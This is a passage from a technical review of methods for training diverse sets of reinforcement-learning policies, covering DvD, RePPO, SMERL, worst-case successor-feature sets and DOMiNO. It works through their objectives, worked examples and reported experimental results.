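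Jiang and colleagues tested PDO in a simulated dogfight against a programmed opponent, with five policies and five seeds. They sorted the policies into a grid of 100 cells by average elevator and roll commands. The baseline, population-based training, replaces bad policies with copies of good ones and has no diversity term.

| Method | Best return | Cells filled |
|---|---|---|
| Population-based training | 968 | 20.2 |
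| DvD | 575 | 33.0 |
| PDO | 972 | 50.8 |

DvD's extra variety came with a loss of about 40% of the best return, despite a mechanism meant to drop diversity when it did not help, while PDO lost none. However, the cells are based on the pilots' control inputs, which are close to what the determinant spreads out directly, and do not measure how different the flights were.

### Actions in states a policy never reaches

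DvD samples states from the experience of the whole population, so it can score a policy on states that only other policies visit. Suppose policies 1 and 2 always take the left route, and policy 3 takes the right route, which has a junction partway along. If policies 1 and 2 would turn opposite ways at the junction, DvD can count them as different even though neither ever reaches it.

If the sample contains the start and the junction, and each action is written as 0 or 1, the three policies have embeddings (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). With l = 1, the determinant is 0.40. The first two policies have identical occupancies, so a determinant computed from successor features would be zero.

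Comparing actions can be misleading even in states that a policy visits. Fu and colleagues drew three paths across a five-by-five grid, two along the diagonal and one along the edge. People would call the two diagonal paths the most alike, but one standard measure of the difference between actions puts them 1/2 apart and the first diagonal path only 1/8 from the edge path. In a football example, a player far from the ball can raise the diversity score by acting at random, without affecting the team's play.

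If two paths share no cells, the distance between their occupancies is the same whether they run side by side or at opposite ends of the grid. Successor features can correct this if the features include position, because ψ then contains the average position. Two different paths still get the same ψ if their features have the same averages.

*AutoQD* (Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, 2025) retested DvD-ES using a Vendi Score based on occupancies. The score is computed from the eigenvalues of a similarity matrix and gives an effective number of different policies. For the four policies on a line, it is 2.0 when they are clustered and 2.9 when they are evenly spaced. Across six control tasks, DvD-ES scored between 1.00 and 1.58, so its policies visited nearly the same states in nearly the same proportions. The embedding may not be the only cause, because DvD can also switch off its diversity term.

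The same experiments suggest that robustness doesn't always come from variety. On a walking task where DvD-ES had an effective population of 1.06, its best policy still coped well with changed friction, scoring 1,204 against 1,430 for AutoQD. Because the population had hardly any variety, that success must have come mostly from one robust gait. DvD-ES did much worse when the robot's mass changed, scoring 114 against AutoQD's 296.

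### Successor features in the kernel

Replacing x with ψ in the kernel removes unvisited states from the comparison, but makes training harder. A policy's successor features depend on the environment as well as on its network, so software cannot simply differentiate through them. The gradient has to become a diversity reward, as with the squared distance in the previous section. For log det K, the reward for policy i is φ(s,a)·gᵢ, where

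gᵢ = −(2/l²) Σⱼ (K⁻¹)ᵢⱼ k(ψᵢ, ψⱼ)(ψᵢ − ψⱼ).

With two policies, g₁ is a positive multiple of ψ₁ − ψ₂, so policy 1 earns reward for the features it already shows more than policy 2 does. The algorithm must also estimate every ψ from runs.

With more policies, some pairs attract. Suppose three policies lie in a row, with similarity a between neighbours and b between the outer two. The determinant is 1 − 2a² − b² + 2a²b, which rises with b as long as b is below a². At the spacing used earlier, b is 0.14 and a² is 0.37, so the outer two attract each other. They still move outwards because the middle policy repels them more strongly. How each pair interacts therefore depends on where the other policies are.

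Several papers come close to this design. *A Unified Algorithm Framework for Unsupervised Discovery of Skills* (2022) applies a determinantal point process to the trajectories of different skills. AutoQD (Hedayatian and Nikolaidis) computes cosines of random combinations of state and action and averages them over the discounted occupancy, so the resulting vectors are successor features. The distance between two of these vectors approximates a metric on occupancies that is zero only when the occupancies are the same. AutoQD uses the vectors in a Gaussian kernel only to evaluate finished populations. During training, it uses them to derive behaviour descriptors for an archive.

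The nearest match that trains a population directly is RePPO, from Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning*. It describes each policy by the expected discounted sum of features, which is ψ without the scaling factor, and puts these vectors in a Gaussian kernel. In place of the determinant, it starts from a sum over pairs:

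Σ fᵢ − Σ √(fᵢfⱼ) exp(−‖bᵢ − bⱼ‖²/ℓ²),

where f is a policy's return, b is its vector of summed features, and the second sum covers each pair once. Two policies with high returns pay more for overlapping than two poor ones. Hedayatian and colleagues prove that the gradient for each policy is an ordinary policy gradient under a reward that combines the extrinsic reward with a weighted sum of features.

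Unlike the determinant, a sum over pairs does not always favor even spacing. Suppose the four policies on a line all have a return of 1 and the kernel is the same as before. The penalty is then 2.04 for the clustered population and 2.10 for the evenly spaced one, so the population with copies scores higher on the objective. Halving the length-scale reverses the order, with penalties of 2.00 for the clustered population and 0.41 for the evenly spaced one.

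The exact objective can also reward poor performance. If four policies are identical and each has return f, the sum is 4f − 6f = −2f, so each policy can raise it by performing worse. Hedayatian and colleagues found that training became very unstable when the weight on the extrinsic reward turned negative. RePPO therefore fixes that weight at one and limits the size of the diversity term, so it does not follow the exact gradient.

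On four simulated walking tasks, RePPO trained 32 policies and had the highest product of average return and Vendi Score among the methods tested. The comparison covered mostly archive methods and did not include DvD or DOMiNO, so we can't conclude from these results whether a sum over pairs works better than a determinant. Pushing policies apart lowered the average return, but the best policy still performed close to the best one from independent training.

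In the video game Seaquest, variety improved the best policy. All the independently trained policies patrolled near the sea floor. In four of five seeds, RePPO's best policy worked just below the surface and outscored them all.

Hedayatian and colleagues also trained sets of five language-model variants to solve mathematics problems in different styles. For the small model Qwen3-1.7B, the Vendi Score rose from 1.04 to 1.85, while average accuracy fell from 42.3% to 41.3%. One variant added Python code to its solutions and another wrote in itemized lists. The five together solved about as many problems as five trained independently, because the features described how a solution looked and the variants differed mostly in presentation.

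## Robustness and discrimination: two indirect ways to get a varied set

DvD includes a measure of variety directly in its objective. Two other methods from the same period pursue variety indirectly, by optimizing for something else. SMERL trains policies that an observer could tell apart by the states they visit. A method from DeepMind builds a set of policies whose best member performs well even under the worst-case reward. Neither goal guarantees variety, because policies can be distinguishable while barely differing, and a single policy can be enough to handle the worst-case reward.

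### Recognizable skills above a floor on return

Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020) introduced SMERL, short for structured maximum entropy reinforcement learning, in *One Solution is Not All You Need*. The agent trains in one environment and later gets a handful of trial runs in a changed one, M′. Ideally its set of policies Π would solve

max over Π of [ min over M′ of ( max over π in Π of the return of π in M′ ) ].

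The agent picks its best policy for the changed environment, and the set should do well even in the worst such environment. Since the agent never sees M′ during training, Kumar and colleagues substitute a problem it can work on:

maximize I(τ; z) subject to R(z) ≥ R* − ε for every z.

Here z is a label that selects which policy a shared neural network runs, τ is the resulting trajectory, R(z) is that policy's return and R* is the best return. The mutual information I measures how much observing the trajectory reduces uncertainty about the label. With five equally likely labels, it is 0 if the policies behave identically and log 5 if the trajectory always identifies the label.

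In practice a second network, the discriminator, guesses the label from one state at a time, and its estimate q(z|s) supplies the diversity reward log q(z|s) − log p(z). With five labels this is 0 when the discriminator does no better than chance and about 1.61 when it is certain. (The paper states that the mutual information with single states, summed over a run, is a lower bound on I(τ; z). That is true of the average but not of the sum, which can exceed log 5. For runs of fixed length, the same policies maximize both.)

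The diversity reward switches on only when the return is high enough:

reward = r + c · 1[R ≥ R* − ε] · (log q(z|s) − log p(z)).

The bracketed term is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Kumar and colleagues estimated R* by training soft actor-critic (SAC), the standard algorithm that SMERL builds on. For the main experiments they set c to 10 and ε to a tenth of R*. On the walking task the agent earned about 4.5 per step, while the diversity reward could add as much as 16. The bracketed term therefore has to keep the policies on task, rather than the balance between the two rewards.

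Unlike the ratio α, a fixed gap ε does not depend on the zero point of the reward. Setting ε to a tenth of R* loses this advantage, because R* depends on the zero point. On the cheetah task, where returns are negative, ε must be a tenth of the absolute value of R*.

### Which changes the set should survive

Kumar and colleagues connect the two problems for one class of environment changes. A changed environment belongs to the class if its best policy has a return within ε of the optimum in the original environment and produces the same trajectories in both. The typical case is a new obstacle on the agent's usual path, since the detour was already available and only slightly worse.

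By definition, the best policy for each environment in the class is near-optimal in the original. Conversely, every deterministic near-optimal policy is best in some environment in the class, such as one that keeps the original dynamics and rewards only the actions that policy takes. A set containing every deterministic near-optimal policy therefore includes a best policy for every environment in the class. Kumar and colleagues argue that maximizing I(τ; z) produces this set if the dynamics are deterministic and there are at least as many labels as policies in the set.

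The condition on labels is hard to meet because the number of deterministic policies can grow exponentially with the number of states. The main experiments used five labels. Kumar and colleagues note that with too few labels, one needs a metric on trajectories to measure how much better one choice of policies is than another, and mutual information does not provide such a metric.

Even with enough labels, the argument has a gap. In the three-route task with a floor of 0.9, the deterministic near-optimal policies are left and middle, so two labels should be enough. That pair reaches the highest possible mutual information, log 2. Pairing left with the mixture (0, 0.8, 0.2) also reaches log 2, because the two policies never share a route, so every trip identifies its policy. The practical algorithm happens to break this tie because it checks the return of each episode, and a trip along the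 right route, which earns 0.7, gets no diversity reward.

### The perturbation tests

The main tests used a simulated cheetah that had to reach a goal, and a simulated walker and hopper that had to move forward at a target speed. After training, Kumar and colleagues put an obstacle in the way, applied a force to a joint for a few steps, or disabled some of the motors. In each changed environment, they ran all five policies once, then ran the best one five more times.

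Over three seeds, SMERL was at least as robust as plain SAC in every type of test, whether SAC had one policy or five. Five SAC policies beat a single SAC policy in all but one type of test, so some of the gain comes from having several tries. Leaving the diversity reward on all the time usually worked no better than SMERL, but did better on the walker with failed motors. Under the strongest perturbations, every method failed most of the tests.

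Returns for individual SMERL policies, from one seed, show where having a choice mattered.

| Change | Best policy in training: original return | Same policy after the change | Best of the five after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, force 90 | 663.9 | 191.0 | 635.2 |
| Cheetah, force 500 | −72.3 | −669.5 | −283.7 |
| Cheetah, obstacle height 0.5 | −72.3 | −68.5 | −68.5 |
| Walker, force 50 | 894.2 | 787.6 | 787.6 |
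| Walker, force 90 | 894.2 | 34.6 | 122.2 |

The hopper is the clearest success, because its best policy lost most of its return while another lost almost nothing. On the cheetah, the same policy was best at every obstacle height, so the other four added nothing. Some of these numbers are noisy. One cheetah policy scored −133.1 with no obstacle and −79.1 with a low one.

The walker's results fit the first condition of the theory. As the force grew, the best policy for the changed environment became a worse policy in the original one, and SMERL's performance fell. The second condition can hold only approximately in these tests, because a push on a joint alters every policy's motion at least slightly. Kumar and colleagues chose c and ε by how well they worked on a cheetah test with an obstacle, so the method was not tuned on the original environment alone.

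### Recognizable policies can be nearly identical

A discriminator can tell policies apart by any reliable difference, however small. Park, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, point out that mutual information stays the same under any invertible transformation of the states, so shrinking every difference between policies a thousandfold would not change it. DIAYN, whose diversity reward SMERL borrows, learned to make the four-legged Ant hold various postures without going anywhere.

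*CIC* (2022) gives an even simpler case, a ten-by-ten grid with four skills. If each skill moves to a different neighbouring cell, mutual information is maximal, even though the skills explore only four of the hundred cells.

A common remedy is to show the discriminator only the body's position, so that policies must go to different places to be told apart. Park and colleagues note that this means choosing one kind of variety in advance and neglecting the rest. Their method rewards distance travelled in the state space. *Language Guided Skill Discovery* (2024) describes a wider shift from mutual information to distances, which makes the result depend heavily on the choice of metric. SMERL requires a minimum return, which rules out standing still when the task is to run, but two running policies that differ only in the angle of one joint can still meet it.

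Training can also miss larger differences that would score higher. In *Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features*, Zahavy and colleagues prove as Lemma 1 that discrimination is a convex maximization. With the other policies fixed, the objective for policy z is

Σ d_z(s) log( p(z) d_z(s) / Σₖ p(k) dₖ(s) ),

where d_z is its state occupancy and the outer sum runs over states. Up to a constant, this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the set's average occupancy to d_z. The divergence is convex in both arguments, and the average changes linearly with d_z, so the whole expression is convex in d_z. Discrimination therefore has the same trouble with local maxima as squared distance, even with a perfect discriminator.

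In Zahavy and colleagues' experiments on a simulated walker, a discrimination reward produced less variety than rewards that directly lower the correlation between successor features. They suspect that policies trained only for return were already easy to tell apart, and that training could not move away from those policies. They judged variety by watching videos rather than measuring it, so the evidence is only suggestive.

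### Sets built for the most hostile reward

The DeepMind method drops the task reward altogether. Zahavy, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering a set of policies for the worst case reward*, consider every reward of the form w·φ with ‖w‖ ≤ 1. The agent will learn w only after training, and will then use whichever of its policies scores highest. The goal is

max over Π of [ min over ‖w‖ ≤ 1 of ( maxᵢ ψᵢ·w ) ].

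The designer first fixes the set of policies, then an imagined opponent picks the reward, and then the agent chooses a policy from the set. A set of similar policies seems easy to exploit in this order, because one reward can penalize them all.

Searching over whole sets is hard, so the algorithm adds one policy at a time:

1. Train the first policy on a random reward.
2. Find the w for which the best policy in the set scores lowest. This is a small convex problem.
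3. Train a new policy on that reward.
4. If it scores higher than the current set on that reward, add it and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

Zahavy and colleagues prove that every added policy strictly raises the worst-case score, and that when the algorithm stops, no single further policy could raise it. If the m entries of every ψ are non-negative and sum to one, no set can score above −1/√m. Zahavy and colleagues also show that m policies with no features in common can reach this bound. The score is negative because the opponent can attach a penalty to every feature.

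In a grid world with several kinds of item, they also measured average performance on 500 random rewards, a measure the algorithm does not optimize. The algorithm needed four policies to reach an average of 0.1, while two simpler ways of choosing training rewards needed seven and nine. On simulated bodies, the policies included several ways of moving and some "yoga poses".

The worst-case method's early lead did not last when Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva tested it independently in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer* (2022). They measured average performance over rewards that were weighted averages of the features. In a four-room grid, the worst-case method built the best set for the first five rounds and then stopped improving. In a treasure-hunting task, it learned nothing new once it had solved the task with the lowest attainable value.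 Their own algorithm, which keeps training on rewards where the current set may fall furthest short, continued to improve.

### One policy is enough

The later successor-features paper explains why the worst-case method stops. For any reward, the best policy in a set scores as well as the best mixture of its policies, because the score is linear. The inner maximum can therefore run over the convex hull of the successor features, the region that contains all their mixtures. Von Neumann's minimax theorem then allows the minimum and maximum to change places. Against a fixed ψ, the worst reward points in exactly the opposite direction and gives −‖ψ‖. So

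worst-case score of a set = −(distance from the origin to its convex hull).

A new policy helps only if it brings the hull closer to the origin. By Lemma 2 of the paper, the procedure is a fully corrective Frank–Wolfe method for minimizing ‖ψ‖. Frank–Wolfe methods minimize a convex function over a polytope by repeatedly finding the corner furthest in the downhill direction. The fully corrective version then recomputes the best mixture of all corners found so far. Each corner is a policy, and the downhill direction is the worst-case reward. The error shrinks by at least a constant factor per round, so coming within ε of the best score takes on the order of log(1/ε) rounds.

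Let π* be the policy with the smallest ‖ψ‖ among all policies, including random ones. No hull can come closer to the origin than π*, so the set containing only π* already has the best possible worst-case score.

The three-route task, without its floor on return, confirms this.

| Set | Worst-case score |
|---|---|
| Left | −1 |
| Left, middle | −1/√2 ≈ −0.71 |
| Left, middle, right | −1/√3 ≈ −0.58 |
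| Even mixture (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) alone | −1/√3 ≈ −0.58 |

The worst reward for the three pure routes gives each of them −1/√3, so being able to choose among them doesn't help. The even mixture's vector has length √(3 · 1/9) = 1/√3, so its worst score is also −1/√3. Robustness to a worst-case linear reward therefore does not require a varied set.

The two sets perform very differently under other rewards. If w is a random unit vector, the best of the three pure routes earns 0.53 on average and the even mixture earns 0. The worst-case score does not reflect this difference, even though that difference is the main reason for having the set.

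Restoring the floor on return does not help, because the policies that meet it still form a convex region. At α = 0.9, the even mixture has a return of 0.883, just below the floor, but the policy (0.371, 0.355, 0.274) meets the floor and attains the best worst-case score by itself.

The worst-case paper had come close to this result. It noted that the single policy most robust to any reward has the smallest successor features, and called this policy "diverse" because it spreads its time evenly. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022), which covers penalties that keep a policy close to a random one, makes the related point that any single random policy can count as a hedge against an opponent who perturbs the reward. In a grid world, weakening the penalty made the policy nearly deterministic and robust only to a weaker opponent.

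### When a set still helps

The single-policy result depends on allowing random policies. If each policy in the three-route task must stick to one route, a single policy scores −1 and only all three together reach −0.58. In longer tasks, requiring deterministic policies may still not force variety, because one such policy can circle through three rooms and spend a third of its time in each.

The algorithm can also produce several policies because it starts far from π*. Its first policy maximizes a random reward, which almost always has a corner as its optimum. If that policy is left, the next worst-case reward penalizes only the left route, and training might return middle. The reward after that leads to right, and the algorithm stops with three policies. But middle and right were tied at the second step, and if training had returned an even mixture of them, the hull would already have contained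 (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and the algorithm would have stopped with two policies. The amount of variety therefore depends on the starting point and on how training breaks ties. On the walker, where Zahavy and colleagues wanted eight different ways to stand, the worst-case reward gave no further diversity after three rounds.

The minimax step also requires the set of possible rewards to be convex, and with real changes to a task it often isn't. Suppose either the left or the middle route closes for good, and taking the closed route earns nothing. An agent that knows both routes can try each and keep the open one, which guarantees it 0.95. No single policy above the original floor of 0.9 can guarantee more than about 0.54. If the closed route instead varied at random from trip to trip and the agent had to choose in advance, the opponent could set the odds so that the set of policies guaranteed only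 0.49. In SMERL's tests, as in the first case, the change stayed in place while the agent tried its policies, so the results are compatible with the single-policy theorem.

Discrimination also has a worst-case guarantee, again for a single distribution. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the average state occupancy of skills that maximize mutual information is the best starting point for adapting to a reward chosen by an adversary, if the agent adapts by an idealized step directly in the space of occupancies. In the three-route task this average is again the even mixture. The separate skills can miss many of the corners, because except in special cases there are at most as many distinct skills as states, while the number of corners can grow exponentially. An agent that can try the skills one by one still has alternatives to choose from. In a simple navigation test, SMERL's six policies took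 distinct paths to the goal, while nearly all of plain SAC's runs went straight there.

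## DOMiNO: maximizing distance between successor features under a return constraint

Discrimination and worst-case robustness only partly control how much the policies vary. Zahavy and colleagues analysed both in their 2021 paper on successor features, and also proposed rewarding policies directly for having different successor features. Their algorithm, Diverse Successive Policies, trains one policy at a time. In 2022 they introduced DOMiNO (Diversity Optimization Maintaining Near Optimality), which trains the whole set together, and in 2023 they presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

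### Adding one policy at a time

Diverse Successive Policies works as follows:

1. Train the first policy on the extrinsic reward alone, and use its return as the estimate of v*.
2. Compute a diversity reward from the successor features of the finished policies.
3. Train a new policy to maximize this reward while keeping its return at or above αv*.
4. Run the new policy to measure its successor features, add it to the set, and return to step 2.

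Training is approximate, so a later policy sometimes earns more than the first. The algorithm then raises its estimate of v*.

Zahavy and colleagues tried two diversity rewards of their own. The first, the average reward, is −φ(s)·ψ̄ in state s, where ψ̄ is the mean of the finished policies' successor features. If two finished policies have opposite successor features, these cancel out in the mean, so the reward doesn't penalize a new policy for resembling either one. This can happen only if some features take negative values, as velocities do. The second, the minimum reward, avoids this problem by using the lowest value of −φ(s)·ψₖ over the finished policies k in each state.

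Both rewards lower the correlation between successor features, which is not the same as increasing the distance between them. In the three-route task with a floor of 0.9, suppose the first policy always goes left and the second always goes middle. The minimum reward is then −1 for the left and middle routes and 0 for the right route, and the average reward is half as large. Under either reward, the third policy should take the right route as often as the floor allows, which gives route frequencies of (2/3, 0, 1/3). This policy still goes left on two trips out of three, so its squared distance from the first policy is only 2/9. The mixture (4/11, 4/11, 3/11) is at a squared distance of 0.61 from both earlier policies. The minimum reward doesn't lead to this mixture because it is computed with the most similar finished policy in each state separately. If that policy were instead chosen once,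 using the new policy's averages, the best response would be (4/11, 4/11, 3/11).

Before training, both rewards pass through an exponential rescaling that magnifies small differences, which helps when many policies are alike. (The appendix prints the denominator as 1 − exp(τ), with τ = 3. This would make the rewards negative and reverse their order. The denominator should be 1 − exp(−τ).)

The experiments used simulated bodies from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of movement tasks. Each run trained eight policies at α = 0.9 for a million steps each. On the standing task, the two-legged Walker learned to stand on both legs or on either one, to hold the free leg forwards or backwards, to spread its legs, and to stamp. The minimum reward gave more variety on this task than the average reward. On the walking task, the average reward produced one gait with high knees and another with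 one leg lifted. All but one of the Walker policies met the return constraint.

A simulated dog trained only on the standing reward always stood on four legs. With the minimum reward, it found several ways to stand on three and still earned a high return. In simpler tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, the policies were mostly mirror images of each other, with one swinging clockwise and another anticlockwise.

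Zahavy and colleagues did not measure variety, saying that researchers had not agreed on how to measure it, and they did not repeat the runs with different random seeds. The results are good evidence that policies can come to look different while still meeting the return constraint, but they do not show how much variety the method produces or how reliably.

### A gradient used as a reward

When all the policies train together, every diversity reward depends on policies that are still changing. DOMiNO handles this with a general method from Zahavy and colleagues' earlier paper, *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*.

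Suppose the goal is to minimize a function f of the occupancy d. If f is convex, its value at every point is that of its highest tangent plane there:

f(d) = max over λ of [λ·d − f*(λ)].

Here λ is the slope of a plane and f*(λ), called the Fenchel conjugate, sets its height. Minimizing f then becomes a game between two players:

min over d of ( max over λ of [λ·d − f*(λ)] ).

The policy player chooses d to minimize λ·d for a given λ, which is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward −λ. The cost player uses "follow the leader", which picks the λ that would have done best against the average of all the earlier policies. This λ is ∇f(d̄), the gradient of f at the average occupancy d̄ of those policies.

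In each round, the policy therefore trains on the reward −∇f(d̄). To maximize a diversity function instead, the sign changes, and the reward for policy i is

r_d(s,a) = ∂Diversity / ∂dᵢ(s,a).

The gradient-as-reward rule turns any differentiable diversity function into a reward that a standard reinforcement learning algorithm can maximize.

When f is convex, as in imitation learning, the average occupancy converges to the best one. DOMiNO lacks this guarantee because maximizing a squared distance means minimizing a concave function. A concave function lies below its tangent planes, so the first equation no longer holds. Zahavy and colleagues note that when f is not convex, the same game still gives lower and upper bounds on the best value, but these can be too far apart to ensure a good solution.

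### Pushing away from the nearest policy

DOMiNO's first objective adds up each policy's squared distance to its nearest neighbour:

Diversity = ½ Σᵢ minⱼ ‖ψᵢ − ψⱼ‖², with j ≠ i.

The DOMiNO paper calls this nearest-neighbour distance the "Hausdorff distance", but its definition is not the standard one. The paper defines the distance between two sets as the smallest squared distance between a point in one and a point in the other. The standard Hausdorff distance is the largest distance from any point in either set to the closest point in the other. For the sets {0, 5} and {0} on a line, the paper's distance is 0 and the standard one is 5.

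To find the reward, write j* for the policy nearest to policy i. Since ψᵢ = Σ dᵢ(s,a) φ(s,a), raising the entry dᵢ(s,a) by a small amount changes ψᵢ by that amount times φ(s,a). The chain rule then gives

r_d(s,a) = φ(s,a)·(ψᵢ − ψⱼ*).

Kolev, Vlastelica and Martius (2025), in *Dual-Force*, write out this derivation in full.

Policy i gets a positive reward for features it shows more often than its nearest neighbour. Suppose one feature is 1 when the left foot is off the ground and 0 otherwise. If policy i lifts that foot 70% of the time and its neighbour 40%, the feature adds 0.3 to policy i's reward at every step with the foot raised. If policy i is also the neighbour's nearest, the feature subtracts 0.3 from the neighbour's reward at every such step. The reward grows as the policies separate, so small early differences can decide the direction in which each policy changes. If two policies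 have exactly the same successor features, the reward does not drive them apart.

The formula leaves out part of the gradient. Moving policy i also changes the distance for every policy k that has i as its nearest neighbour. The full gradient is

φ(s,a)·[ (ψᵢ − ψⱼ*) + Σₖ (ψᵢ − ψₖ) ],

where the sum covers those policies k. With two policies, the missing term only doubles the reward, but with three it can reverse the direction. Place three policies at 0, 0.5 and 3 along a single feature. DOMiNO's reward pushes the middle policy to the right, away from its neighbour at 0, with strength 0.5. The full gradient is 0.5 + 0.5 − 2.5 = −1.5, which pushes it left, into its neighbour, because that widens the larger gap on the other side.

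In this case the omission helps, because the sum can be higher for a set that contains duplicates. In the three-route task at α = 0.9, the policies left, middle and (4/11, 4/11, 3/11) are each 0.61 from their nearest neighbour in squared distance, so they score ½ × 3 × 0.61 = 0.92. Two copies of left and one middle score ½ × (0 + 0 + 2) = 1. An algorithm that maximized the sum exactly would therefore favour a set with a duplicate. DOMiNO rewards each policy for increasing its own distance while treating the others as fixed, so a policy that is close to another is always rewarded for moving away.

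### A preferred distance

The repulsive reward never stops pushing, however far apart the policies are. DOMiNO's second objective adds an attraction that takes over beyond a chosen distance ℓ₀. Zahavy and colleagues named it after the Van der Waals forces between atoms, which repel at short range and attract at long range. With ℓᵢ for the distance from policy i to its nearest neighbour, the objective is

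Σᵢ ( 0.5 ℓᵢ² − 0.2 ℓᵢ⁵ / ℓ₀³ ).

The derivative of one term with respect to ℓᵢ is

ℓᵢ − ℓᵢ⁴/ℓ₀³ = ℓᵢ (1 − (ℓᵢ/ℓ₀)³).

The derivative of ℓᵢ with respect to dᵢ(s,a) is φ(s,a)·(ψᵢ − ψⱼ*)/ℓᵢ. Multiplying the two cancels ℓᵢ and leaves

r_d(s,a) = (1 − (ℓᵢ/ℓ₀)³) φ(s,a)·(ψᵢ − ψⱼ*).

This is the repulsive reward times a factor that depends on the distance. Here are some values for ℓ₀ = 1.

| Distance ℓ | Factor | Policy's term in the objective | Effect |
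|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.119 | pushes the policies apart |
| 1 | 0 | 0.300 | none |
| 1.2 | −0.728 | 0.222 | pulls them together |

At a distance of ℓ₀, the diversity reward is zero and the policy can focus on the task. Kolev and colleagues note that letting ℓ₀ go to infinity recovers the purely repulsive objective.

The attraction also removes the preference for copies if ℓ₀ is small enough for all n policies to be exactly ℓ₀ from their nearest neighbours. Each policy's term is at most 0.3ℓ₀², so one very distant policy cannot make up for two identical ones. With such an ℓ₀, the highest total is 0.3nℓ₀², which a set with copies cannot reach because each copy contributes zero.

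Zahavy and colleagues chose the powers in the formula to keep the reward simple. They also tried other powers, which made little difference to the final return or diversity, although some made diversity grow more slowly during training.

### Ten policies in one network

DOMiNO stores all its policies in a single neural network. At the start of each episode it draws a label z at random from 1 to n, and the network receives this label along with the state. Zahavy and colleagues argue that this needs less experience than training policies one after another, because the algorithm solves one problem instead of n. They did not test this claim by comparing DOMiNO with Diverse Successive Policies.

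For each policy, the algorithm keeps two running averages, one of the extrinsic reward and one of the features. After each run it updates them by

new average = β × old average + (1 − β) × average over the run.

On the Control Suite, β is 0.9 for rewards and 0.99 for features, so the averages cover roughly the last 10 and 100 updates, respectively. The reward average has to respond quickly because it determines whether a policy is currently below the floor. The feature average moves slowly, which keeps the diversity reward from changing too abruptly. Every policy starts with the same feature average, so the diversity reward is zero until the policies' runs begin to differ.

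These averages include the first steps of each run, before the policy has settled into its long-run behaviour. Zahavy and colleagues estimate the resulting error at about 5%, because the simulated bodies settle quickly compared with the length of a run. They also tested a version in which the network predicts discounted successor features, and it did about as well, although they had found in 2021 that discounting reduced variety.

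The first policy trains only on the extrinsic reward, and the running average of the reward it earns is used to estimate v*. The minimum return required of the other policies therefore rises as the first policy improves. *Trajectory First* (2025), a later paper that adopts DOMiNO's reward, identifies this estimate as key to learning. If the first policy gets stuck at a low return, the others can meet the minimum without doing the task well.

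Each of the other policies has its own Lagrange multiplier μ. Adding the constraint gives policy i the reward r_d + μr, where r is the extrinsic reward. The shortfall αv* − dᵢ·r determines how fast μ rises or falls.

A multiplier that grew without limit would make the rewards very large and destabilize learning. DOMiNO therefore passes μ through a sigmoid, σ(μ) = 1/(1 + e^(−μ)), which always lies between 0 and 1, and uses the reward

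σ(μ) r + (1 − σ(μ)) r_d.

The ratio of the two weights, σ(μ)/(1 − σ(μ)), equals e^μ. The bounded version can therefore weight the two rewards in any proportion that a positive multiplier could, while limiting their overall scale. Training starts with σ(μ) = 0.5, so both rewards have equal weight.

A sigmoid is almost flat where its output is near 0 or 1, so a multiplier that reaches either end barely moves afterwards. This can happen early in training, when a policy stays below the floor for a long time. Diverse Successive Policies (Zahavy et al., 2021) counters this with a small bonus for weights near the middle of the range.

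DOMiNO's network also predicts future extrinsic reward and future diversity reward separately, using two outputs called value heads. For each reward, the algorithm calculates how much better each action was than expected, then combines the two results using the weights above. Zahavy and colleagues found this more stable than a single prediction because the two rewards can have very different scales.

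### Why a fixed weight is not enough

Keeping the multiplier fixed may not single out the correct mixture, even if its value is right. In the earlier example with a fixed diversity reward for the right route, the correct mixture only tied with always going left and always going right, even at the critical weight of 10/3.

Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Every strategy, including always playing rock, has an expected gain of zero against an opponent who plays all three moves with equal probability. But a player who always plays rock will lose once the opponent adjusts. Similarly, the solution of a constrained problem and the multiplier must be best responses to each other.

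DOMiNO's loss includes a small bonus for randomness, which makes the best policy unique for each weight on the task reward, but the policy is still very sensitive to that weight. If the same example includes such a bonus with a coefficient of 0.01, the ratio of the probability of going right to that of going left is exp((1 − 0.3μ)/0.01), where μ here is the fixed weight on the task reward. At μ = 3.3, the policy goes right 73% of the time and its return is 0.78, well below the floor of 0.9. At μ = 3.4, it goes right only 12% of the time and leaves much of the permitted loss in return unused. The correct mixture requires a weight of about 3.36, which would be very hard to guess in advance.

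Adjusting the multiplier during training does not guarantee success either. Szepesvári simulated a problem with one state and two actions, in which the best policy takes each action half the time. The policy converged when the multiplier changed much faster than the policy did. When the policy changed faster, it kept swinging between always taking one action and always taking the other. He adds that nearly all papers on this kind of two-speed training have the policy change faster. DOMiNO's learning rate is ten times higher for the multipliers than for the network, but the two use different optimizers, so we cannot tell from these rates which effectively changes faster.

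Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, construct a simple problem in which no weighted sum of the rewards can produce the best policy, and conclude that classical multiplier methods can fail on it too. To fix this, they make the multiplier part of the state the agent observes and keep updating it while the policy runs. The agent's actions then provably follow the best policy, even though no fixed multiplier would produce it. DOMiNO has no such guarantee. Zahavy and colleagues describe its training as a game between three players, who control the policy, the diversity reward and the multiplier, and leave it to others to prove that it works.

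### Return and diversity on the walker

Most of DOMiNO's experiments used the standing Walker. Others tested walking, a dog with 38 action dimensions, and a two-legged body in a different simulator. At α = 0.9, ten policies trained with the repulsive reward produced much the same range of stances as Diverse Successive Policies had. This time Zahavy and colleagues also measured variety with the nearest-neighbour objective and repeated each setting with five seeds.

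The first experiments varied α and the number of policies. For a given α, sets of different sizes had about the same return, so the return floor worked at every size. Lowering α reduced the return and allowed more diversity. At the same α, larger sets had lower diversity scores, as expected when more policies share the same space.

The walking task was an exception, as a lower α did not always increase diversity. Lowering α cannot reduce the attainable diversity, so the search must have missed more diverse sets. Zahavy and colleagues suggest that the multiplier tends to keep returns almost exactly at αv*, and policies with a lower return are not necessarily more varied. They also suggest that "half walking" at α = 0.5 may be less stable than proper walking, which would make distinct versions harder to find.

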